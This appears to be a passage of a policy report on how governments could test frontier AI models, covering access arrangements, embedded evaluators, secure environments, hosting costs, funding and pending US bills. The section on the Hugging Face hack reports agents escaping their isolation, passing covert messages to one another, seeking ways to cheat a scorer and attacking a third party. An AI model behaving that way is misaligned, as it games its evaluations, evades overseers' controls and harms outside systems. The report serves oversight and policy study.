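It matters a good deal because whoever runs the machine can usually watch the tests and stop them. If a government tests a model on the company's servers, the company can see the questions, but running the model on a government machine means the company has to trust officials with its weights. Closed models mostly stay on their developers' servers. Developers' reluctance, the risk of theft and the software needed to run the models are bigger obstacles to moving them than a shortage of chips, since holding a very large model would take only about 1% of a national supercomputer.

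The table compares four arrangements. Two of the examples are not tests of frontier models. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's model for scientific research, and CAISI is developing test methods with the non-profit OpenMined.

| | Company's interface | Evaluators inside the company | Shared secure environment | Government machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview | Accenture and METR at Anthropic | CAISI's research with OpenMined | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos |
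| Who pays | The tester, unless the developer supplies free tokens | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | Whoever the two sides agree on | The government |
| Who can watch | The developer | The developer | Ideally, neither side sees the other's secrets | The government |
| Who can cut off access | The developer, or a government with power over it | The developer | Either side | The government, though the developer can withhold newer models |
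| Who decides what to publish | The tester, within any agreement | The evaluator, after the developer's redactions | Both sides, in advance | Mostly the government |
| Who bears the risk of theft | The developer if a login leaks, the tester if secret questions leak | The developer | Both | The developer, which could lose its weights |

### Testing through the company's interface

A tester who uses the company's interface normally pays by the token, like any customer, but some developers waive the charge. METR has received access and free tokens from companies, and pays its staff from donations. Free tokens help a small testing body a great deal, since a full set of week-long coding tests could cost $378,000, but they also let the company decide how thorough the test can be.

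If the tests run on the developer's servers, the developer can record every prompt. This hardly matters for a public benchmark, but a question about building a nuclear weapon may contain a secret even if the model can't answer it. The developer could also train its next model to look harmless on the recorded questions. A contract can forbid the developer to keep or study the prompts, but the tester can't easily check that it complied. The tester also can't easily confirm that the model answering is the one the developer plans to release.

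A company can also refuse access altogether. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. That month the White House wanted American officials to go first, so Anthropic may have had little choice.

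Ordinary customers can publish their results, subject to the developer's terms of use. Testers with special access usually sign an agreement about what they may disclose, and their own government may restrict them further. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the halt to CAISI's public reports as a pause while agencies carry out the president's executive order. The halt would have applied no matter whose machines CAISI used for its tests.

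The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the main risk on the tester's side is stolen credentials. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be much more serious, because the thief could use the model until someone noticed.

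METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how a small organisation tries to prevent leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules mainly prevent leaks through conversation and shared computer systems, and they limit how much any one employee could give away.

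### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate it from the inside. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators get access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. This lets them check both what the models can do and whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

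Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, more than twice AISI's yearly budget. However, the money is for building capacity in general, and only part of it will go towards examining Anthropic.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture and acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is big enough to do without Anthropic's fees. But it also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

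METR, which began similar work at Anthropic in October, is less exposed to this pressure because it doesn't take payment for its assessments. Its donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few evaluators can raise that much, and METR still relies on companies to give it access.

Control over publication has caused the most open conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. One proposal for protecting trade secrets was to have employees observe the evaluators at work. Another would stop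 evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time.

Both proposals would cause problems for a government. Staff may be less willing to report a concern while a colleague is watching, and a testing body would need a separate team for each developer. If all of the roughly 33 people CAISI could afford in 2026 were evaluators, it could assign six or seven to each of the five companies it has agreements with, leaving nobody to compare the companies' models.

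METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report from this arrangement, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

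METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers know that important evidence is missing. But they can't check METR's reasoning. METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

Redaction would be less of a problem for a government if its own evaluators worked inside the developer, as a draft bill in Congress proposes. Officials with security clearances could read the full evidence and act on it, while the public saw only a summary. The public would then have to trust the government as well as the developer.

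Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. A government can use both. Embedded evaluators can find problems that never show up in an interface, and outsiders can repeat the tests that don't need inside information.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in their design. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages through a system for installing software. About 1,200 of them used this channel to look for ways to cheat, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

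OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for six days to investigate the behavior of AI agents. Two were from METR, and the third was from Redwood Research, on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate about what the agents did and why, and OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry would cover. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free API credits for the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry.

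The redactions seem fairly light. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures, including details of how long the transcripts were. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

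The limits on scope were more serious. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, whether the company's own investigation was sound, or whether its planned fixes would help. The inquiry also did not cover two matters OpenAI had disclosed: that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that its own systems remained compromised after 13 July.

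Goyal and colleagues present the case as an example of how little authority outside auditors have, even after a serious incident. They note that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that California's AI safety law didn't require OpenAI to report the hack because it defines reportable incidents narrowly, around deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. One reader in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI alone for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested making such investigations compulsory after severe enough incidents.

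The investigators defended the inquiry and called it an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them over a thousand complete transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and answered their questions while its own staff were still working out what had happened. When the investigators complained that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided more.

The investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relationships with companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing, but they stood by their substantive conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not face the same pressure.

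OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the METR and Redwood researchers' assessment informed the company's own analysis, and that OpenAI also brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The METR and Redwood researchers did not see the report before it was published or check its claims.

Their inquiry is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but it offers almost no evidence on whether OpenAI could prevent another attack, which is what a government would most want to know. METR had argued in July that independent researchers should also trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the proposed fixes address those causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

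The case also supports putting evaluators inside companies. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a testing agreement limited to upcoming releases would not have covered it.

### A secure environment that neither side fully controls

A company may refuse to hand over its model weights, and a government may refuse to hand over its secret test questions. In principle, both can load them into a protected system that runs the test and releases only the results they have agreed to share.

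One way to build such a system is with chips that keep data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't easily read it. The hardware first produces a signed record of the software it is running, which both sides can check. The developer then loads the model, and the government loads the questions. The system can also record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. If the developer later proves that its released model has the same fingerprint, the government knows that it tested that model.

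CAISI began work on related methods with OpenMined in March 2026. *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026) reports that they will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing it or getting a copy. They aim to make it possible to test AI systems when trade secrets, data protection or national security rule out sharing models, data or test questions. NIST plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards. The agreement covers research on methods, so it doesn't give CAISI access to any company's model.

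The approach works best for a fixed list of questions with clear answers, because the system can return a score and little else. It works less well for long agent tests, because evaluators need to read the records of the agent's work, which may contain secrets of both the government and the developer. If each side can remove whatever it considers sensitive from those records, the dispute over redactions returns.

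Shared control also gives each side a veto, since either can refuse to approve the software, withdraw its data or object to releasing a result. Someone still has to own the building and maintain the machines. Encrypted memory makes it harder for that owner to spy, but researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such protections, and a hostile state would have good reason to look for more. A testing body might reasonably trust this kind of system with a moderately sensitive cyber test long before trusting it with the design of a nuclear weapon.

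### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company planned to work with Microsoft on the installation, and researchers at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. By late August, OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year.

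The purpose was research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists uses such as studying how plutonium ages, and officials spoke of analysing data and designing better experiments. The use closest to testing is work on "effective guardrails against biological threats". The laboratory had previously worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing its models' reasoning. But using o3 to plan an experiment doesn't test whether o3 is dangerous, and the laboratory has no say over whether OpenAI releases a model.

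OpenAI's arrangement with Los Alamos still shows that a leading developer will put a closed model on a government machine under some conditions. The government provides the chips, the electricity and the secure building. Researchers can ask about secret work without sending their questions to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI can't switch this copy off as easily as it could close an online account, though its contract may let it withdraw permission to use the model. If someone stole the weights from the lab, the theft would endanger the public, and OpenAI would bear most of the commercial loss.

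The arrangement doesn't necessarily give the laboratory white-box access. A company can install a model so that staff can send it prompts but can't read its activations or retrain it. A testing body that negotiated a similar deal would need to ask explicitly for those rights and for a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is also a science program. It aims to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data in a platform where AI can speed up research. The platform could help testers, but only if the department gave them time on it and developers let them examine models there.

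Another Energy Department project does include testing. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million investment in the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories. The agency reported that its limited AI infrastructure kept it from quickly evaluating models for nuclear threats. Part of the money will pay for systems to build, deploy and "rigorously test" AI models for nuclear security. The rest will go to tracking wildfires and assessing radiation emergencies, so AI testing could receive far less than $28.4 million.

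This project probably has more direct value for oversight than running o3 on Venado, even though it is much smaller than a national supercomputer. The agency's staff have the classified knowledge needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons.

### How many chips would hosting take?

Developers keep the size of their best models secret, so this calculation uses an illustrative model with two trillion weights. If each weight takes up one byte, the model needs:

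2 trillion × 1 byte = 2,000 gigabytes

Many AI chips have 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 25 of them can hold the weights. Even if each of Venado's 2,560 chips had only 80 gigabytes, the model would fill about 1% of them. The share stays small for larger models and for weights stored more precisely, in two bytes each:

| Model | Chips to hold the weights | Share of Venado | Share of Isambard-AI |
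|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 13 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 trillion weights, one byte each | 25 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 trillion weights, two bytes each | 50 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 trillion weights, one byte each | 125 | 4.9% | 2.3% |

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. For each token, it stores two sets of numbers in every layer. Suppose it has 100 layers and each set contains 1,024 one-byte numbers:

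2 × 100 × 1,024 ≈ 200,000 bytes per token

A hundred agents working at once, each with 100,000 tokens in context, would then need another 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 more chips. Some models use much less memory per token, and testers could run fewer agents at a time. But 50 chips is a reasonable estimate for a testing body that wants to run many long tests in parallel.

Renting 50 chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost $125 an hour, or $90,000 for 30 days. A year would cost about $1.1 million, slightly more than IFP estimates CAISI could spend on all its compute in fiscal 2026. CAISI could therefore afford the chips for a few one-month tests a year, but not for a permanent copy of every leading model.

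Hosting could also make long tests cheaper. By an earlier estimate, one run of a week-long coding task writes 10 million tokens and costs about $700 through Anthropic's interface. If each of the 100 hosted agents wrote 30 tokens a second, they would finish 100 such runs in just under four days, and the chips would cost about $116 per run. All 540 runs in the earlier example would take roughly three weeks and cost about $63,000 instead of $378,000.

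That saving is an upper limit. Agents often wait for programs to finish, which leaves chips idle, and the estimate excludes engineers, security and any fee to the developer. If idle time doubled the length of each run, the test would need more chips to fit into a 30-day window. Public machines could easily provide them, since doubling the chips to 100 would still use less than 4% of Venado.

### Permission, security and software

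Hosting a closed model requires the developer's permission. OpenAI had good reasons to give it to Los Alamos, a prestigious customer that wanted to use the model rather than judge it. A developer has less to gain from giving its weights to an examiner who might find an embarrassing flaw or persuade officials to delay a release. CAISI can't require developers to hand over weights, and even the EU's AI Act doesn't mention weights in its list of the access that the AI Office may demand.

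Security is the best reason for a company to refuse. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposed an enlarged CAISI with its own protected computers. It cited an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to verify and evaluate frontier models. Those chips would hold between two and ten copies of the model in the example above and, at $2.50 an hour each, would cost roughly $3 million to $11 million a year to rent. The memo put the cost of setting up the whole centre at $155 million to $275 million.

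The memo recommends a core facility with no connection to outside networks, built to the research organisation RAND's Security Level 5, which should withstand attacks by the most capable states. It warns that such a facility would take a long time to build and that hosting models at the centre without one would carry an unacceptable risk of theft. It suggests borrowing computers from the Energy Department's laboratories for less sensitive tests.

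The memo also cites Gladstone AI, a consulting firm, which found that neither existing data centres nor AI companies were secure enough to stop a determined state. This weakens the companies' objection a little, because a copy on a classified government network might be safer than the original. But a second copy of the weights still gives thieves a second target. If each site had a 2% chance of theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 4%. Testers can reduce the added risk by deleting the copy after a few weeks.

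Models reached real outside systems during several tests in 2026, so testers who host a model also need facilities that isolate it well from other networks.

Software may cause the longest delays. A developer writes its own programs for splitting a large model across many chips, and tunes them for the hardware it uses. Some companies train and run their models on chips that national laboratories don't have. A government would need either the developer's code, which is a trade secret, or months of engineering to replace it. It would also need the product's tools and safeguards, or its test results might not apply to what customers use.

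At Los Alamos, about seven months passed between the agreement and the announcement that o3 was running. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks before the announcement, so the laboratory's model was no longer the company's newest. Scientists can do useful work with a slightly older model, but a testing body with 30 days of early access can't spend seven months on installation. It would have to prepare the machine in advance, agree with each developer on a standard way to load models, and practise with open-weight ones.

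Using government machines is worth the effort for tests that involve the most sensitive secrets, such as those about nuclear weapons, and for long studies that need full control of the weights. Most tests of cyber or coding ability can run on the company's servers with much less trouble.

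## What would it take to close the gap?

About $93 million a year would pay for a full-sized CAISI and the week-long tests costed earlier. That is six times what CAISI had in fiscal 2026, but less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. CAISI would also need a legal right to test models, because without one it would still depend on developers' permission. Chips are the smallest of the three shortages, except for the few tests that need a copy of the weights on a secure government machine.

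### What a full-sized CAISI would cost

In May 2026 IFP estimated the cost of two versions of CAISI. A "limited" CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. An "equipped" one, at $84 million, would carry out every task the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives it. This version would test more often and help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI. Its budget would be close to the $89 million AISI gets.

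IFP listed CAISI's tasks, estimated the staff each would need, at about $350,000 a person, and added percentages for everything else. The staff numbers in the table are each cost divided by $350,000, and the figure for leadership and support is what remains after subtracting the other items.

| Part of the $84 million budget | Cost | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
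| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Other overheads | $6.5 million | |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million | |
| Compute | $5.7 million | |

With compute at 8% of staff costs plus overheads, and contracts and grants at 10%, the total is 1.18 times that base:

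base = $84 million / 1.18 ≈ $71.2 million

compute = 0.08 × $71.2 million ≈ $5.7 million

That is about 7% of the total. At $378,000 a round, it would pay for 15 rounds of week-long tests a year, but testing ten models in four fields takes 40. If CAISI first spent about $1 million on shorter cyber tests of ten models, it could afford week-long tests in all four fields for only three of them. The limited version, with $1.8 million for compute, could pay for week-long tests of one model in all four fields.

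IFP's compute budget is therefore enough to test carefully chosen targets, but not to test every leading model thoroughly. Raising compute to $15 million would fix the shortfall and, with the rest of the budget unchanged, increase the total by 11% to $93 million. But if test costs then tripled in a year, the centre would need $45 million for compute, and the total would reach about $124 million. If tests keep getting longer, a budget that ties compute to staff costs won't keep up with the cost of testing.

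IFP also assumes that a finished set of tests can run for many years before it needs a major update, so CAISI can build most of its tests early and then move the engineers to other work. Recent experience suggests that tests go out of date sooner. Models are already too capable for part of Epoch AI's MirrorCode and, when run without a token cap, for AISI's narrow cyber tasks. CAISI would probably need most of those 70 people permanently.

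### Who would pay?

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032, less than IFP's limited version. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" at a committee meeting in June. He offered one amendment to raise the amount to $100 million and another to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, then withdrew both. The committee's chairman also wanted more money but didn't want to endanger the bill.

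The $100 million figure comes from the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the draft would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. The higher pay may matter as much as the $100 million. By late July CAISI had lost its director and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

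An authorisation of $100 million would cover the $93 million estimate if Congress then appropriated all of it. However, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

The administration could act sooner. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible, so raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of the flexible part. NIST's other laboratories would lose that money. Other agencies could also buy tests from CAISI or lend it staff, but IFP doubts that such stopgaps could support even the limited version.

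Developers could pay instead, through a levy. Splitting $84 million a year equally among the five companies with CAISI agreements would cost each about $17 million. IFP prefers a foundation that could accept money from companies and philanthropies for fellowships and joint projects, while Congress pays for CAISI's core work, so that developers' donations don't fund the tests themselves.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund for outside assessors. An independent organisation would manage it, which would reduce the antitrust risk of competitors funding a shared project. The fund would set standards for assessors, such as experience in attacking models and good internal security, and approve their methods.

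Developers could also contribute free tokens, as some already do for METR. Running a test costs the developer less than the list price, so this may be the cheapest way to close the compute shortfall. But a developer could limit how many free tokens it gives when it expected bad results, unless a law let the testing body decide how many a test needs.

Countries can save money by dividing the work. If CAISI and AISI each tested ten models in four fields, they would spend about $30 million on tokens between them. If each took two fields, they would spend $15 million and could use part of the savings to repeat a sample of each other's tests.

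But pooling works only if both institutes can access the same models, or at least trust and share each other's results. Conner leaves open whether the unpublished American framework bars developers from sharing models abroad. If it does, AISI could still receive CAISI's findings but couldn't check them. Pooling with smaller institutes would be easier for open-weight models, which they can test without anyone's permission.

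### Secure chips and borrowed experts

In mid-2025, the Federation of American Scientists proposed an enlarged centre, called CAISI+, that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, on top of the setup cost. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and the secure computers that IFP's costing leaves out. Its director could warn the president directly about an AI threat. The Federation also asks the White House to study whether the government needs new powers to demand access to models, but it doesn't propose a specific power.

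The memo's timetable called for full operation by early 2027, with construction of the most secure site starting 12 to 18 months into the project. CAISI's regular appropriation was no higher in fiscal 2026 than when the memo appeared, so the 2027 date is no longer realistic. Borrowing the Energy Department's classified computers first, as the memo suggests, would produce results sooner than waiting for a new building.

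A more recent plan would also borrow experts. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists suggested that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors under the June executive order. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are research organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The centres would check models against the government's standard, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Their contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on developers' money.

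The centres would add skilled staff and secure buildings faster than CAISI could. They would also provide a second opinion on the NSA's decisions, though not a fully independent one, because the Defense Department would choose and fund the assessors. The department includes the NSA and has its own dispute with Anthropic.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of this kind for the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The centre would develop ways to evaluate models and could compete with industry for staff more easily than a normal government office. None of these plans would require a developer to hand over a model.

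### Who would get the right to test?

Four bills would make some form of outside testing compulsory, but they give the job to different people.

| Bill | Who would test | Power over models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Licensed private verifiers, hired by the developer | Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
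| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce can block a release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | An Energy Department programme | Developers can't release a model unless they take part |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Congresswoman Lori Trahan has since revised, would apply its verification rule only to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that these developers' verifiers could see unredacted records and assessments at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Verifiers would no longer face the redaction problem, but officials would learn about the model mostly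 through a private firm.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three recent bills. Under the Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. The sponsors had published an outline on 19 November, and one of them, Don Beyer, said he was still seeking advice on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

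The 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the most explicit right of access. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to provide whatever the programme requested, including code, training data and weights. Refusal would cost at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department also owns supercomputers and has nuclear expertise, so this bill comes closest to combining a right of access with computers that could run the tests. However, officials would need somewhere safe to store the weights.

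The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the July FRONTIER Act both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude's training suggests that threshold is too high, because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have let Anthropic release most of its 2026 models without any government test. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. A threshold based on measured abilities would avoid this problem, though officials would have to test a model before they knew whether the law covered it.

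Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill under which registered evaluators would examine AI companies periodically, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson called the company's proposals sensible policies that it had promoted since June.

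Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators in September for mandatory, independent audits, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". None of the four bills is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

### Why money and access have to come together

Funding alone does not guarantee access to models. Britain's AISI had £66 million a year and some of the world's most experienced testers in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. Doubling AISI's budget would not have changed that. AISI could buy ordinary access once the model was on sale, but not a version without safeguards.

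The reverse problem would arise if Congress gave CAISI a right to test every frontier model but left its budget alone. By IFP's costing, CAISI could spend about $1 million on compute in fiscal 2026. Week-long tests of one model in four fields would cost:

4 × $378,000 ≈ $1.5 million

The money would run out before CAISI finished testing the first model. Shorter tests would cost less, but even with full legal access to a model, an official could miss a danger that appears only with a large token budget, as one did on AISI's simulated company network.

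The July FRONTIER Act had a similar weakness. It created a new Commerce Department office, gave it 180 days to write the main rules, and made it responsible for licensing the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill authorised no money for the office and gave it no special power to hire experts. The office could collect only very limited fees. Without experts, it would struggle to tell a good verifier from a lenient one. The earlier Great American AI Act draft included funding, special hiring power and fee authority, and gave the work to CAISI instead of a new office.

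Even with funding and a legal right to test, the government needs good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the main duties in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. Congress could avoid a long wait by paying CAISI to develop methods now, before any right of access takes effect.

### Objections to expanding public testing

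Critics of developer funding worry that evaluators will go easy on the companies that pay them. Anthropic's draft would ban payments that depend on the results. That rule would stop a crude form of bribery, but a developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one the next year. The July FRONTIER Act would add rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. A levy would give better protection if the government or a pooled fund chose the evaluator, because the developer would pay for the testing without choosing who did it.

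Others ask why the government should repeat private tests. Trahan's office argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the developers. IFP partly agrees but says CAISI should still rerun and review some of industry's tests as an independent check, and develop more precise versions of those that matter most to government. The Great American AI Act draft takes a similar approach and, according to the Cato Institute, would fund government experts to check audit results and run their own tests. Spot checks would cost much less than repeating every test, and developers wouldn't know which claims officials would examine.

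More testers also mean more chances for a leak or an accident, and AISI's security failure shows that public testers can't assume they are safer than companies. The best response to this concern is that government evaluators could do most of their work at the developer, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, without making a second copy of the model.

Political control is a harder problem to address. In 2026 the White House removed a CAISI director after four days and stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Critics can fairly ask whether more money would improve oversight or just create a stronger tool for rewarding friendly companies. Transformer argues that writing CAISI's role into law would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. That protection would be only partial, because the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the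 director under the draft Great American AI Act.

The July FRONTIER Act had more useful protections. To suspend a model for more than 45 days, the Commerce Secretary would have to state in writing why it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, which would make it harder to repeat the secret decisions of June 2026. Requiring publication of at least a summary of the test results would add another check.

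Developers also fear that tests will delay releases. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that adding research centres to the process takes time, but replies that the centres already have the contracts, staff and secure sites. That saves months of preparation, though it can't shorten a 19-day test run. Evaluators who work inside a company could start during training, leaving less to do once the model is ready. Of the bills, the MONITOR Act would make every covered release wait for approval, while the July FRONTIER Act would interrupt a release only in an emergency.

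Setting up the new system would also take time. Hashim and colleagues write that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but that most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every three months, it will grow 64-fold in that time. Until those measures start, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but might have to rely on voluntary tests to identify it.
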